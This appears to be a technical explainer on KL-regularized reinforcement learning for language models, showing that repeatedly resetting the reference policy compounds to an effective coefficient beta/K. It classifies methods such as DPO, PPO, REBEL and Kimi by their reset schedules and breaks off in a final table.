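# Why repeated trust-region updates converge to unregularized reward maximization

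## KL-regularized updates and what it means to reset their reference

Developers use reinforcement learning to train language models after pretraining, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text. The model writes responses to a prompt, a reward function gives each response a score, and an optimizer adjusts the model to make higher-scoring responses more likely. The score may come from a reward model (a second network that predicts which of two responses people will prefer) or from a mechanical check, such as comparing a mathematical answer with the known one. Most reinforcement learning methods for language models also restrain the optimizer, usually with a penalty on how far the model's probabilities move from those of a reference model. Many of them replace the reference model repeatedly during training, which changes the penalty's effect.

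### Policies and KL divergence

A policy, written π, is a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and multiplying the token probabilities gives the probability of the complete response. We can therefore treat the model as a single distribution over whole texts. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) takes this approach. The formulas below are for one prompt, and the same calculation applies to each prompt when there are many.

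The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures how far one policy has moved from another:

KL(π||ρ) = Σ π(y) log(π(y)/ρ(y)), summed over all responses y.

In words, it is the average of log(π/ρ) over responses drawn from π. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat.

Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, A and B, and the policy ρ gives them probabilities 0.2 and 0.8. A new policy π gives each 0.5. Then KL(π||ρ) = 0.5 × log(0.5/0.2) + 0.5 × log(0.5/0.8) = 0.458 − 0.235 = 0.223 nats. A policy that always answered A would have a KL divergence from ρ of log(1/0.2) = 1.609 nats.

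The KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two policies are identical. Unlike an ordinary distance, it depends on the order of the policies, so swapping them in the example gives 0.193 nats instead of 0.223. It also violates the triangle inequality, so the divergence between the first and last policies in a sequence can exceed the sum of the divergences between consecutive ones. The asymmetry is negligible for small changes. If π raises the probability of A only from 0.2 to 0.21, the two directions differ by about 1%.

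Nobody can compute this sum for a real language model because there are too many possible responses. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) explains that practical algorithms instead sample responses from the policy and estimate the divergence by adding up the log-ratios of their tokens. It matters whether the divergence is reported per token or per response, since an average of 0.01 nats per token adds up to 10 nats over a 1,000-token response.

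### One round and its solution

A round is one KL-regularized optimization against a reference policy π_ref that stays fixed until the round ends. The round looks for the policy that maximizes

J(π) = E[r] − β KL(π||π_ref),

where E[r] is the average reward of responses drawn from π. The regularization coefficient β is the price, in units of reward, of one nat of divergence.

This problem has an exact solution, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, used to train models on preference data without a separate reward model. The derivation takes a few lines. First, pull −β out of the objective and put the reward inside the logarithm:

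J(π) = −β E[log(π/π_ref) − r/β] = −β E[log(π / (π_ref exp(r/β)))].

The quantity π_ref exp(r/β) is almost a probability distribution, except that it does not sum to one. Let Z be its sum over all responses, and define

π_new = π_ref exp(r/β) / Z.

Substituting Z π_new for the denominator gives

J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π||π_new).

The first term does not depend on π. The second is at most zero, and equals zero only when π = π_new. So π_new is the unique maximizer, and the maximum value of the objective is β log Z. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) uses the same form, a constant minus β times a KL. The argument allows π to be any distribution, but a neural network can represent only some distributions, and an optimizer with finite data only approximates the best of these.

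Korbak and colleagues interpret the solution as a Bayesian update. The reference policy serves as the prior, exp(r/β) is the evidence, and β determines how strongly the evidence counts.

Comparing two responses a and b gets rid of Z and makes the role of β easier to see:

π_new(a)/π_new(b) = π_ref(a)/π_ref(b) × exp((r(a) − r(b))/β).

A reward gap of β between two responses multiplies the odds in favor of the higher-reward one by e, about 2.72. Because only gaps matter, adding the same bonus to every response to a prompt leaves the updated policy unchanged. Rafailov and colleagues prove this for any shift in reward that depends only on the prompt.

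Take the two responses again, with reference probabilities 0.2 and 0.8, and let A have reward 1 and B reward 0. The formula then gives:

| β | Probability of A after the round | KL from the reference, in nats |
|---|---|---|
| toward infinity | 0.200 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.216 | 0.0008 |
| 1 | 0.405 | 0.109 |
| 0.5 | 0.649 | 0.474 |
| 0.1 | 0.9998 | 1.607 |
| toward zero | 1 | 1.609 |

With a very large β, the exponent r/β is close to zero for every response, so the round returns nearly the reference policy. As β approaches zero, even a small difference in reward multiplies the odds between two responses by an enormous factor. In the limit, the policy becomes the greedy maximizer, which puts all its probability on the responses with the highest reward. Responses that tie for the highest reward keep their relative odds from the reference. A response with zero probability under the reference stays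 at zero for every positive β, because the formula multiplies the reference probability by a finite factor.

The limit assumes that a highest reward exists. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) gives an example without one, in which the base policy is spread over several clusters of points in a plane and the reward is the horizontal coordinate. As the coefficient (written η there, but playing the role of β) falls toward zero, the policy loses the structure of the original data and can diverge from it without limit. Each cluster is a Gaussian, and multiplying a Gaussian by exp(r/β) moves its centre to the right by its variance divided by β, which grows without bound as β shrinks. A language model with a cap on response length has finitely many responses, so a greedy maximizer exists.

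### Two jobs for a KL term

In practice, the same KL term serves two purposes, and it is easy to lose track of which one applies in a given method.

One purpose of a KL penalty is to keep the policy near a base policy π_0 that people have some reason to trust, usually a pretrained or supervised fine-tuned model. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) gives several reasons for such a penalty. It keeps the policy varied, and it keeps the policy in the range where the reward model is valid. The reward model learned from certain kinds of text and may score other kinds absurdly. In the experiments on continuing a text in a given style, the penalty was also part of the task, because the human raters judged style and the KL term was meant to keep the text coherent and on topic. Without the penalty, nothing in the objective for those experiments would explicitly require the text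 to make sense.

Even a perfect reward would not remove the need for regularization. Korbak and colleagues point out that pure reward maximization concentrates the model on the single best text even when the reward captures human preferences exactly. They call this distribution collapse and treat it as separate from the problem of a badly specified reward. Their case is weaker for tasks such as translation, where one good answer may be enough, but they argue that the full distribution is still useful there, for instance as a measure of the model's uncertainty.

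The other purpose is to keep a single update small enough to be reliable. A training algorithm uses samples from the current policy to estimate how a changed policy would perform, and the estimate gets worse as the changed policy moves further from the current one. A KL term measured from the current policy helps keep the update within the range where the estimate is reliable. The current policy doesn't have to be good to serve as this reference, and it is no longer needed as one once the algorithm collects new samples from the updated policy.

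*Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (He, Qu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a penalty toward the initial model, used to counter reward hacking (high scores with poor actual performance), from a restraint toward the current policy, used to keep updates stable. A method can use both at once. *A Comedy of Estimators* describes how the objective of GRPO, a common algorithm for training on checkable answers, combines a restraint relative to the policy that generated the latest samples with a β-weighted KL penalty toward a reference model.

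### Trust regions as penalties and as limits

A "trust region" is the region around the current policy in which the optimizer can rely on its estimates. Researchers had proposed similar updates before two papers by Schulman and various co-authors brought the idea into common use. In 2002, Kakade and Langford had already derived a guaranteed improvement for policies that move only part of the way toward a new candidate.

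*Trust Region Policy Optimization* (TRPO; Schulman, Levine and colleagues, 2015) proved a lower bound on the performance of a new policy. The bound is the performance predicted from the old policy's data, minus a constant C times the largest KL divergence between the two policies in any state. Maximizing it therefore never makes the policy worse, provided the estimates are exact. The theory sets the penalty coefficient at C = 4εγ/(1−γ)², where ε is the largest amount by which an action can be better or worse than the policy's average and γ is the discount factor on future reward. For γ = 0.99, C is nearly 40,000 times ε, which makes the steps tiny.

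So TRPO switches to a hard limit, maximizing the predicted performance subject to KL ≤ δ, where δ is a fixed number of nats per step. It constrains the average divergence over states instead of the largest, because a separate constraint for each state would be impractical.

How different are the two forms? For a single round of the kind solved above, less than one might think. If the limit is KL(π||π_ref) ≤ δ and the limit actually binds, the best policy has the same exponential form as before, with β at whatever value makes the divergence equal δ. In the two-response example, a budget of 0.02 nats corresponds to a β of about 2.17 and raises the probability of A from 0.2 to 0.284. (TRPO measures the divergence in the opposite order, KL(old||new), so its exact solution is a little different, though for small steps the two directions nearly agree.)

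A fixed β and a fixed δ respond differently when the rewards are rescaled. Doubling all rewards at a fixed β has the same effect as halving β. A round with β = 1 would then move A to 0.649 instead of 0.405, and the divergence would more than quadruple. Under a fixed δ, doubling the rewards leaves the resulting policy unchanged and doubles the implied β, because δ fixes the length of the step, while β sets only the trade-off between reward and divergence.

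In *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (PPO), Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) looked for a method that was simpler to run. They note that a single β rarely suits different problems, or even different stages of one problem, and they offer two remedies. The first adjusts β after each update, halving it if the measured KL divergence is below two thirds of a target and doubling it if the divergence is above one and a half times the target. The second, clipping, removes any incentive to push the ratio between the new and old probabilities of each sampled action outside a range such as 0.8 to 1.2.

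"Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms" compares ways of limiting policy updates on seven simulated robotics tasks. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1, clipping averaged 0.82, the best adaptive penalty 0.74 and the best fixed penalty 0.72. With neither clipping nor a penalty, the average was −0.39, worse than random, largely because of very poor performance on one task.

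PPO's clipping is closely related to a KL penalty, although the clipped objective has no KL term. *KLip-PPO* (Colletti and Holzinger, 2026) shows that a KL penalty whose coefficient varies from sample to sample exactly reproduces the gradient of the clipped objective. That coefficient is a step function that jumps at the edge of the clipping band.

The robotics policies in these experiments started as untrained networks, and training was meant to move them far from that starting point. Language-model training adopted the same methods, but its starting policy already contains most of what makes the model useful.

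### Resets and chained updates

Each round of PPO's main loop ends by resetting the reference: the newly optimized policy replaces the stored old one and becomes the reference for the next round. This is right when the KL term serves as a trust region, because the region should be centered on the policy that produced the current samples.

The reference in the β-weighted penalty can also be reset. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the KL penalty toward a reference model as the most popular regularizer as of 2026, and says the reference is usually the instruction-tuned model but can be an earlier checkpoint from reinforcement learning. In the second case, the formula in the code stays the same, but the reference is a policy that reinforcement learning has already changed.

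The objective that He and colleagues propose makes the range of possibilities explicit. It splits the penalty between the base policy π_0 and the current policy π_t:

β [α KL(π||π_0) + (1 − α) KL(π||π_t)], with α between 0 and 1.

The solution replaces the reference in the single-round formula with a blend proportional to π_0^α × π_t^(1−α). At α = 1, every round is regularized only toward the base policy π_0. Any α above zero keeps some pull toward π_0, but at α = 0 the only reference is the policy from the previous round, π_t.

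He et al. give a reason to let the reference move. They argue that a separate penalty and clipping rule confine the policy to the overlap of two regions, which shrinks as the current policy moves away from the base policy. In their test on a helpfulness dataset, two PPO variants with the split penalty won 88% and 90% of comparisons against the initial model, while standard PPO won 81%. Another language model judged the comparisons, so the win rates mainly reflect that model's preferences. The two variants also kept part of their penalty on π_0.

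A chained update is a sequence of rounds in which the reference is reset to the latest policy after each round, with no remaining penalty toward the base policy. It starts at π_0, and each round k produces π_k with π_{k-1} as its reference, ending at π_K after K rounds. The names of current methods don't always make clear whether they fit this description.

Each round of a chained update has its own KL penalty or limit, and each step can be as small as the trainer likes. What do many of these steps add up to when measured against the base policy rather than the previous step?

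## Telling whether a training method resets its reference

A method's end point depends on whether its reference policy moves during training. Labels such as "online" and "iterative" usually describe only how a method collects its data. Two losses that differ in a single symbol can have very different end points, one near the base policy and the other at the greedy maximizer.

### A test for papers and code

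Three questions settle most cases:

1. Which policy stands in the denominator of the log-ratio, log(π/π_ref)?
2. When, if ever, does the training loop replace that policy?
3. Does any other term still refer to the base policy?

In a chained update, the denominator holds a recent policy, the loop keeps replacing it, and nothing else refers to π_0.

The log-ratio doesn't always sit in a term labelled "KL". In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) with PPO it is usually inside the reward, where He and colleagues write it as a deduction of β log(π/π_ref) for each token. Other methods have no visible penalty at all. Taking logarithms of the single-round solution gives

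β log(π_new(y)/π_ref(y)) = r(y) − β log Z.

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, show how a family of methods turns this identity into a regression (they write η for 1/β). The optimizer samples responses and minimizes the average of

(β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) − r(y) + c)²,

where c is an estimate of β log Z. Searching the code for "KL" would turn up nothing here. But if c is exact, the minimizer is the KL-regularized solution, with π_ref as its reference.

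PPO and GRPO reweight old samples using an importance ratio, which divides the new policy's probabilities by those of the policy that generated the samples. This ratio is easy to confuse with the ratio to the reference policy, but it is present even when β is zero. Code often stores the two denominators under names such as old_log_probs (for the sampling policy) and ref_log_prob (for the reference), and only ref_log_prob matters for the test. Huang and colleagues analyze a variant of PPO that needs no importance ratio because it draws fresh responses before every gradient step, but it still penalizes divergence from the policy at the start of the round.

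The reset schedule is determined by the code that loads the reference's weights and any code that later overwrites them. In a pipeline with several stages, the "initial model" that a configuration file lists as the reference can be the final model of the previous stage. The reference is then fixed within each stage, but the pipeline resets it once per stage. Resuming an interrupted run can also reset the reference by accident, if the script loads it from the latest checkpoint.

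The schedule also determines how many rounds a run has. A run of 2,000 gradient steps that resets its reference every 500 steps has four rounds, however many batches of samples it draws.

The most common other term is a second penalty toward π_0. He and colleagues note that some methods instead replace the reference with a supervised loss on example text. That loss also restrains the policy, but it pulls the policy toward a dataset, and the formulas for KL-regularized rounds don't cover it. Names can also mislead. Huang and colleagues call their general chained update Approximate Policy Mirror Descent, but they point out that Lan used the same name in 2023 for a method with a gradually shrinking penalty toward the initial policy.

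### Why fresh samples do not settle the matter

It is tempting to assume that a method which trains on responses from the newest policy also measures divergence from the newest policy. Huang and colleagues set two losses side by side that show otherwise. Both draw two responses a and b from the current policy π_t, and both minimize the average of

(β log(π(a)/π_ref(a)) − β log(π(b)/π_ref(b)) − (r(a) − r(b)))².

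Subtracting one response's log-ratio from the other's cancels Z, so there is no c to estimate. REBEL fits these differences in log-ratios to differences in reward. Its on-policy version has the same loss as the squared-loss version of online DPO, except that π_ref is π_t in REBEL and π_0 in online DPO.

In the two-response example with β = 1, if every round reaches its minimum, both methods give A a probability of 0.405 after one round, because π_t and π_0 are still the same policy when that round begins. REBEL's second round starts from 0.405 and multiplies the odds by e again, which raises the probability to 0.649, and a third round raises it to 0.834. Online DPO already has zero loss at 0.405, so it stays there no matter how many fresh responses it draws.

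The sampling distribution still matters in practice because it determines which pairs carry the most weight, and therefore where a network of limited capacity fits well. But if the network can fit every pair, and every response has some chance of being sampled, the minimizer depends only on the reference, β and the reward.

A reference can also move without fresh samples. Fu and Xue (2026), in *TPMM-DPO*, describe sDPO, which splits a fixed preference dataset into parts and uses the policy trained on one part as the reference for the next. They also describe TR-DPO, which has a "hard" variant that periodically replaces the reference during training on existing data. According to Huang and colleagues, the second response of each pair in REBEL's original formulation can come from the base policy, while the current policy stays in the denominator.

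### Methods that reset at every iteration

Kimi K1.5 and K2, two language models from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, are probably the clearest large-scale examples. In a February 2026 analysis, Xu, Lu and colleagues write each step of the underlying algorithm as maximizing E[r] − β KL(π||π_t), which is exactly the single-round problem with the newest policy as the reference. The Kimi developers solve it by regression, with π_t in the denominator. They replace the exact normalizing term with the average reward, which adds extra pull toward π_t but none toward π_0, so the method still resets its reference.

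Huang and colleagues put REBEL in the same group, along with REFUEL, its extension to multi-turn conversations. Direct Nash Optimization, which learns from preferences, also uses the current policy as the reference for each batch of updates.

Iterative DPO resets its reference if each round uses the previous round's model as the reference, which is how Fu and Xue define the standard version. Their equation sets the reference for round t + 1 to π_t, whereas plain DPO keeps one reference throughout. They ran three rounds on a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. After each round, the model wrote new responses, a reward model ranked them, and Fu and Xue swapped 10% of the preference labels to simulate noise. The win rate against the supervised model's responses, as judged by another language model, peaked after round two and fell in round three. Fu and Xue blame label noise carried from round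 to round through the reference. But the policy had also had three rounds to move away from its starting point, and the experiment can't fully separate the two explanations.

However, the label "iterative DPO" is not enough to tell whether a method resets its reference. People also use it for the loop in which the current model writes responses and a judge ranks them, and that loop works with either a fixed or a reset reference in the denominator.

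### Periodic resets

Some developers keep the reference for many updates and then replace it. Huang and colleagues list ProRL, a recipe for long reinforcement learning runs, and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 as examples of periodic resets. The ProRL developers reported that the KL penalty toward a fixed reference can eventually dominate the loss and slow changes to the policy, so they reset the reference to speed them up again. This deliberately loosens the regularization. The policy can move further because the penalty no longer measures its drift from before the reset, which also makes the runs hard to audit.

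Immediately after a reset, the KL divergence from the reference is zero. It grows during the round and falls back to zero at the next reset. A training log that plots this divergence therefore shows a sawtooth, which can stay low for the whole run while total drift keeps increasing. (The sawtooth is also a handy way to spot resets in a run whose code nobody has published.)

DeepSeekMath, an earlier model for mathematics, was trained with a method that resets the reference when the reward model is retrained. This is a chained update, but successive rounds optimize different rewards, so any sum over the rounds has to track which reward each one used.

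OAPL and KARL, two regression methods related to Kimi's, also periodically replace the reference with the learned policy. All of these methods keep the reference fixed between resets, so each interval is one long round.

### Fixed references

DPO and IPO use different losses on the same kind of preference data, and both keep their reference fixed. Online IPO samples new responses from the current policy but also keeps a fixed reference in its loss. The target of all three methods is a single update from π_0, and training for longer does not change it.

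A\*-PO and SPO also keep a fixed reference in their original formulations. They estimate the normalizing term from samples, as OAPL and KARL do, and their losses look much like those of OAPL and KARL but differ in the denominator. DRO and QRPO keep a fixed reference too. DRO learns its baseline with a value function, and QRPO converts rewards to quantiles so that Z has an exact formula.

A fixed reference determines the policy that training moves toward, but a run may stop well before reaching it. Huang and colleagues construct a problem in which a simple policy gradient method, with or without a penalty toward the base policy, needs exponentially many steps to get close to the highest reward. They present resetting the reference as the remedy, because a strong penalty toward a recent policy keeps each round easy to solve while the policy continues to improve.

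### No KL term

DAPO, an open-source reinforcement learning system, omits the KL penalty and relies on a clipped objective, as does Open-Reasoner-Zero. Both compare the current policy only with the one that generated the samples, which appears in the denominator of the importance ratio.

These objectives have no term pulling the policy toward π_0, and the unclipped objective is the expected reward, so they target the greedy maximizer from the first step. That makes them at least as unanchored as a chained update. But they don't consist of KL-regularized rounds, and they have no β from which to calculate how much regularization remains. Clipping slows the policy's movement within an update, but we can't use it to predict how far the policy will move over many updates.

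### RLHF with PPO: small steps toward a fixed target

In RLHF with PPO, the reward includes a penalty for moving away from the supervised model, so the method is not the chain that the clipping rule alone would suggest. He and colleagues describe the combination of penalty and clipping as maximizing the expected advantage (reward relative to the policy's average) minus β KL(π||π_0), subject to KL(π_t||π) staying below a threshold.

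The constraint moves with the policy, while the objective stays fixed. In the two-response example with β = 1, the objective peaks when A has a probability of 0.405. A policy that starts at 0.2 climbs toward this value in small steps. Beyond it, any further increase would add more divergence from π_0 than reward. Halving the permitted step makes the policy take more steps but doesn't change where it ends. So this is not a free chain, and with exact optimization it ends where one update from the base policy would. GRPO with a fixed KL reference works the same way.

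The split penalty of He and colleagues, with its weight α on π_0, also has a fixed end point, though it may be a long way off. Let z_t be the log-odds between two responses under π_t, and Δr the difference in their rewards. Their closed-form solution then gives

z_{t+1} = α z_0 + (1 − α) z_t + Δr/β.

Setting z_{t+1} equal to z_t gives z = z_0 + Δr/(αβ). The rounds therefore converge to the policy that a single update from π_0 with coefficient αβ would produce. With α = 0.1 and β = 1, that coefficient is 0.1, and the probability of A converges to 0.9998. A method can keep a permanent pull toward the base policy and still end up very close to the greedy maximizer, so we need to check how strong the pull is as well as whether it exists.

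### Moving averages and KL triggers

Some methods move the reference gradually toward the policy and never reset it to the current policy. In *EMA Policy Gradient*, Zhang and Ba (2026) use an exponential moving average of the policy's parameters as the reference, and they report that it improves algorithms such as GRPO when combined with their estimator of the KL term. They name TR-DPO and WARP as precedents, though those methods apply the KL penalty to whole sequences and theirs applies it to tokens.

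Suppose that after each step the reference's parameters move 1% of the way toward the policy's. The reference is then a weighted average of the base model's parameters and those of later policies. The base model's weight in that average is 0.99^n after n steps, which is about 37% after 100 steps and less than 1% after 500.

In the two-response example, let the only parameter be the log-odds of A, and assume the policy is always at the optimum for its current reference, so its log-odds exceed the reference's by 1/β. Each averaging step raises the reference's log-odds by 0.01/β. After 100 steps they have risen by 1/β, the same amount as one full reset. A moving average therefore acts like a chain of resets spread over time, with about one round per 100 steps in this case. A real policy lags behind the optimum, so its reference moves more slowly, but nothing stops it while some response still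 offers more reward.

Li, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Difficulty Curriculum Learning for Direct Preference Optimization*, instead reset the reference based on its KL divergence from the current policy. They train with DPO on progressively harder examples. Every 100 steps, the algorithm checks a running estimate of the divergence over the latest 100 batches and replaces the reference with the current policy if the estimate exceeds 0.05. Nothing else in the loss refers to the supervised model, so each replacement starts a new round of a chained update.

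The number of rounds depends on β as well as on the threshold. In the two-response example, a complete round with β = 10 produces a divergence of only 0.0008 nats, so a threshold of 0.05 would never be reached and the method would behave like DPO with a fixed reference. With β = 1, a complete round would reach 0.109 nats, so a reset can happen before the round is finished. The number of resets can't be read off the settings, so it has to be logged.

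The estimate is also rough. It takes less than 3% of training time because Li and colleagues reuse log-probabilities from the DPO loss, but those are for responses in the dataset, while the KL divergence is an average over responses from the current policy. Thresholds of 0.03, 0.05 and 0.10 gave scores of 8.42, 8.48 and 8.35 on MT-Bench, a test of conversation with a maximum score of 10. The best two scores differ by about as much as scores vary between random seeds, so these results are weak evidence for any particular threshold.

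Fu and Xue's own method builds its reference by averaging the parameters of all the checkpoints so far, with learned weights. Whether the method resets its reference depends on those weights. If the earliest checkpoint keeps substantial weight, the reference still pulls somewhat toward the starting model, but if the newest gets nearly all the weight, the method is an ordinary chain. Fu and Xue add a term that discourages the weights from concentrating on one checkpoint. At the term's best setting, the win rate over the supervised model was 68.4%, compared with 63.0% without it.

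In the table, "chain" means a chained update, and "single update" means that the target is one KL-regularized update from π_0.

| Method | Reference used | Reset schedule | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K1.5 and K2 | Current policy | Every iteration | Chain |
| REBEL, REFUEL | Current policy | Every iteration | Chain |
| Direct Nash Optimization | Current policy | Every batch of updates | Chain |
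| Iterative DPO with the last model as reference | Previous round's policy | Every round | Chain |
| sDPO | Policy from the previous part of the data | Every part | Chain, without fresh samples |
| ProRL, DeepSeek-R1 | Earlier policy from the same run | Periodic | Chain with long rounds |
| DeepSeekMath | Policy at the last reward-model update | When the reward model changes | Chain with changing rewards |
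| OAPL, KARL | Recent learned policy | Periodic | Chain with long rounds |
| DPO, IPO, online IPO | Base policy | Never | Single update |
| A\*-PO, SPO, DRO, QRPO | Base policy | Never | Single update |
| DAPO, Open-Reasoner-Zero | None | None | No pull toward π_0 and no β |
| RLHF with PPO | Supervised model in the reward; previous policy for clipping | Never for the penalty; every iteration for clipping | Single update, reached in small steps |
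| Split penalty with fixed α above zero | Blend of π_0 and current policy | Current-policy part at every iteration | Single update with coefficient αβ |
| EMA Policy Gradient, TR-DPO with soft updates | Moving average of the policy | Continuous | Chain with gradual resets |
| TR-DPO with hard updates | Recent policy | Periodic | Chain, without fresh samples |
| KL trigger of Li and colleagues | Policy at the last trigger | When estimated KL exceeds 0.05 | Chain if it triggers; count the resets |
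| Merged reference of Fu and Xue | Weighted average of checkpoints | Every round | Depends on the weight left on early checkpoints |

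## Computing the regularization left after K rounds

If all K rounds of a chained update use the same reward r and coefficient β, and each round reaches its optimum, they produce exactly the policy that one round from π_0 would produce with coefficient β/K. For example, ten rounds at β = 1 leave the same regularization as one round at β = 0.1.

### The K-round formula

Writing ∝ for "equal up to rescaling", the single-round solution gives π_1 ∝ π_0 exp(r/β) after the first round. The second round has the same solution with π_1 as its reference:

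π_2 ∝ π_1 exp(r/β) ∝ π_0 exp(r/β) exp(r/β) = π_0 exp(2r/β).

The general formula is

π_K ∝ π_0 exp(K r/β),

and the proof is by induction. For K = 0 the exponential equals one and the formula gives π_0, as it should. Now suppose the formula holds after k rounds. Round k + 1 uses π_k as its reference, so

π_{k+1} ∝ π_k exp(r/β) ∝ π_0 exp(k r/β) exp(r/β) = π_0 exp((k + 1) r/β),

and the formula also holds after k + 1 rounds. It therefore holds for every K. A single round has r/β in the exponent and the chain has K r/β, so the effective coefficient is β_eff = β/K. Huang and colleagues give the same formula for the path that their general chained update would follow if it solved every round exactly.

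The intermediate references π_1 to π_{K−1} do not appear in the result. Each is π_0 multiplied by some factors of exp(r/β), so a policy that uses one as its reference includes those factors too.

The objective of the second round makes the effect of a reset more concrete. Since log π_1 = log π_0 + r/β − log Z_1, where Z_1 is the first round's normalizing constant, the penalty in the second round is

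β KL(π||π_1) = β KL(π||π_0) − E[r] + β log Z_1.

Subtracting this from the expected reward gives

E[r] − β KL(π||π_1) = 2 E[r] − β KL(π||π_0) − β log Z_1.

The last term is a constant, so the second round's objective has the same penalty toward the base policy, with the original β, but twice the reward. In round K, the objective has K times the reward and still only one penalty. Dividing by K gives E[r] − (β/K) KL(π||π_0).

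Only the ratio K/β affects the final policy, so a hundred rounds at β = 10 produce the same policy as ten rounds at β = 1. Huang and colleagues use this to regularize each round more strongly and run proportionally more rounds. A large β in a configuration file therefore doesn't show that the overall regularization is strong unless we also know K.

### A running example

In this example, a prompt has three possible responses, A, B, and C. The base policy almost always gives A, sometimes gives B, and gives C once in a thousand tries. The proxy reward, which training optimizes, is highest for C and lowest for A.

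| Response | Base probability | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.900 | 0 |
| B | 0.099 | 1 |
| C | 0.001 | 1.5 |

C might be an excellent answer that the base model rarely finds, or it might be a text that exploits a flaw in the reward model. The formula treats the two cases alike. With β = 1 and exact rounds, it gives:

| Rounds K | β_eff | A | B | C | Expected proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
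| 0 | – | 0.900 | 0.099 | 0.001 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.767 | 0.229 | 0.004 | 0.24 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.545 | 0.443 | 0.012 | 0.46 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.052 | 0.844 | 0.104 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.0002 | 0.400 | 0.600 | 1.30 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 0.000 | 0.004 | 0.996 | 1.50 |

For K = 2, multiplying the base probabilities by exp(0), exp(2) and exp(3) gives 0.900, 0.732 and 0.020. These add up to 1.652, and dividing each by that total gives the probabilities in the table.

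For the first few rounds, the chain looks like a steady shift from A to B, with B overtaking A between rounds 2 and 3. C starts 99 times less likely than B, but each round multiplies its odds against B by exp(0.5), or about 1.65. After K rounds those odds have grown by a factor of exp(K/2), which reaches 99 at K = 9.2, so C overtakes B between rounds 9 and 10.

B's probability peaks at round 5 and then falls, although its reward never changes. Each round multiplies a response's probability by exp(r/β)/Z, so a response gains probability only if its reward exceeds β log Z. *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives this threshold as β log E_ref[exp(r/β)], with the average taken over the reference policy. The threshold rises as the reference improves, from 0.953 in round 5 to 1.034 in round 6, which takes it past B's reward of 1. C has the highest reward,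 so it gains probability in every round.

Because Z is an average, one can predict the outcome of a chain before running it by sampling responses from the base policy, scoring them, and weighting each one by exp(K r/β). The weighted sample should look like π_K. This works well for small K but badly for large K, because π_K then concentrates on responses that the sample may not contain. In the example, a sample of 500 responses has a 61% chance of containing no C. A forecast for K = 10 from a sample without C would give B nearly all the probability, while the chain would give C 60%.

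### Mirror descent

The chained update is a case of mirror descent, a general optimization method that *On the Convergence Rates of Policy Gradient Methods* (2022) traces to Nemirovski and Yudin in 1983. Ordinary gradient descent takes a step that trades off progress along the gradient against the squared Euclidean distance from the current point. Mirror descent, as *Towards Better Training Signal* (2026) describes it, generalizes this to other geometries. It replaces the squared distance with a Bregman divergence, built from a strictly convex function φ:

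D(p, q) = φ(p) − φ(q) − ⟨∇φ(q), p − q⟩.

In words, draw the tangent to φ at q and measure how far φ lies above it at p. If φ is the squared length of a vector, D is the squared Euclidean distance. If φ is the negative entropy, Σ p log p, then its gradient at q is log q + 1, and for two probability distributions almost everything cancels:

D(p, q) = Σ p log p − Σ p log q = KL(p||q).

The expected reward is a linear function of the probabilities, so its gradient is simply the list of rewards. One round is therefore one mirror-descent step with KL as the distance and 1/β as the step size. (People keep the word "descent" even though the policy climbs.)

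*Policy as Data* (2026) explains the two sets of coordinates involved. The primal variables are the probabilities. The dual variables are the log-probabilities, up to a constant that is the same for every response. In the dual coordinates a round is plain addition:

log π_{k+1} = log π_k + r/β + constant.

So the rounds add up in log-probabilities, and a softmax, which exponentiates the totals and rescales them, turns the sum back into a policy.

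A different distance would take the chain to the same end point by a quite different path. If the penalty in the running example were half the squared Euclidean distance, each round would add the rewards directly to the probabilities and then move to the nearest valid distribution. C would jump from 0.001 to 0.668 in the first round, and the policy would be exactly the greedy maximizer by the third. The two penalties have different units, so comparing the number of rounds isn't fair. The important difference is in how they treat C. KL depends on the ratio of new to old probability, so it heavily penalizes raising the probability of a rare response quickly, whereas the Euclidean distance depends only on the difference. Under KL, the probabilities of A and B also never reach zero in a finite number of rounds.

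The choice between KL and squared Euclidean distance matters a lot for someone who plans to stop before the optimum. *On the Convergence Rates of Policy Gradient Methods* remarks that the choice makes little difference, but it studies how fast policies approach the optimum.

The simple sum also depends on the logarithm turning products into sums. *General Munchausen Reinforcement Learning with Tsallis Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (Zhu, Schlegel and colleagues, 2023) replaces the ordinary logarithm with a "q-logarithm" that lacks this property. After several rounds, the policy depends on products of the value estimates from different rounds as well as on their sum, so β/K is not the effective coefficient even if every round is exact. The version with q = 2 beat the one with standard KL across 35 Atari games.

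### When the coefficient changes between rounds

If round k uses its own coefficient β_k, the same substitution puts r/β_1 + r/β_2 + … + r/β_K in the exponent. The effective coefficient then follows from

1/β_eff = 1/β_1 + 1/β_2 + … + 1/β_K.

The coefficients combine like electrical resistors in parallel, so the effective coefficient is smaller than the smallest one used in any round. One weakly regularized round can therefore make the overall regularization weak, even if every other round was strongly regularized. For example, nine rounds at β = 10 followed by one at β = 0.1 give an effective coefficient of 0.092, close to the 0.1 that the last round would have given alone.

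When β varies between rounds, the effective coefficient is the reciprocal of the sum of the 1/β values. For example, if a run spends five rounds at β = 0.5 and five at β = 2, the reciprocals add up to 12.5, so the effective coefficient is 0.08. Dividing the average β of 1.25 by ten rounds would incorrectly give 0.125. A training script that adjusts β automatically, as the adaptive-penalty version of PPO does, should log the value used in each round to make this calculation possible.

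A chain eventually loses all its regularization if and only if the sum of reciprocals grows without limit. The table shows the effective coefficient for several schedules that start at β = 1.

| Coefficient in round k | After 10 rounds | After 100 rounds | In the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (constant) | 0.100 | 0.010 | 0 |
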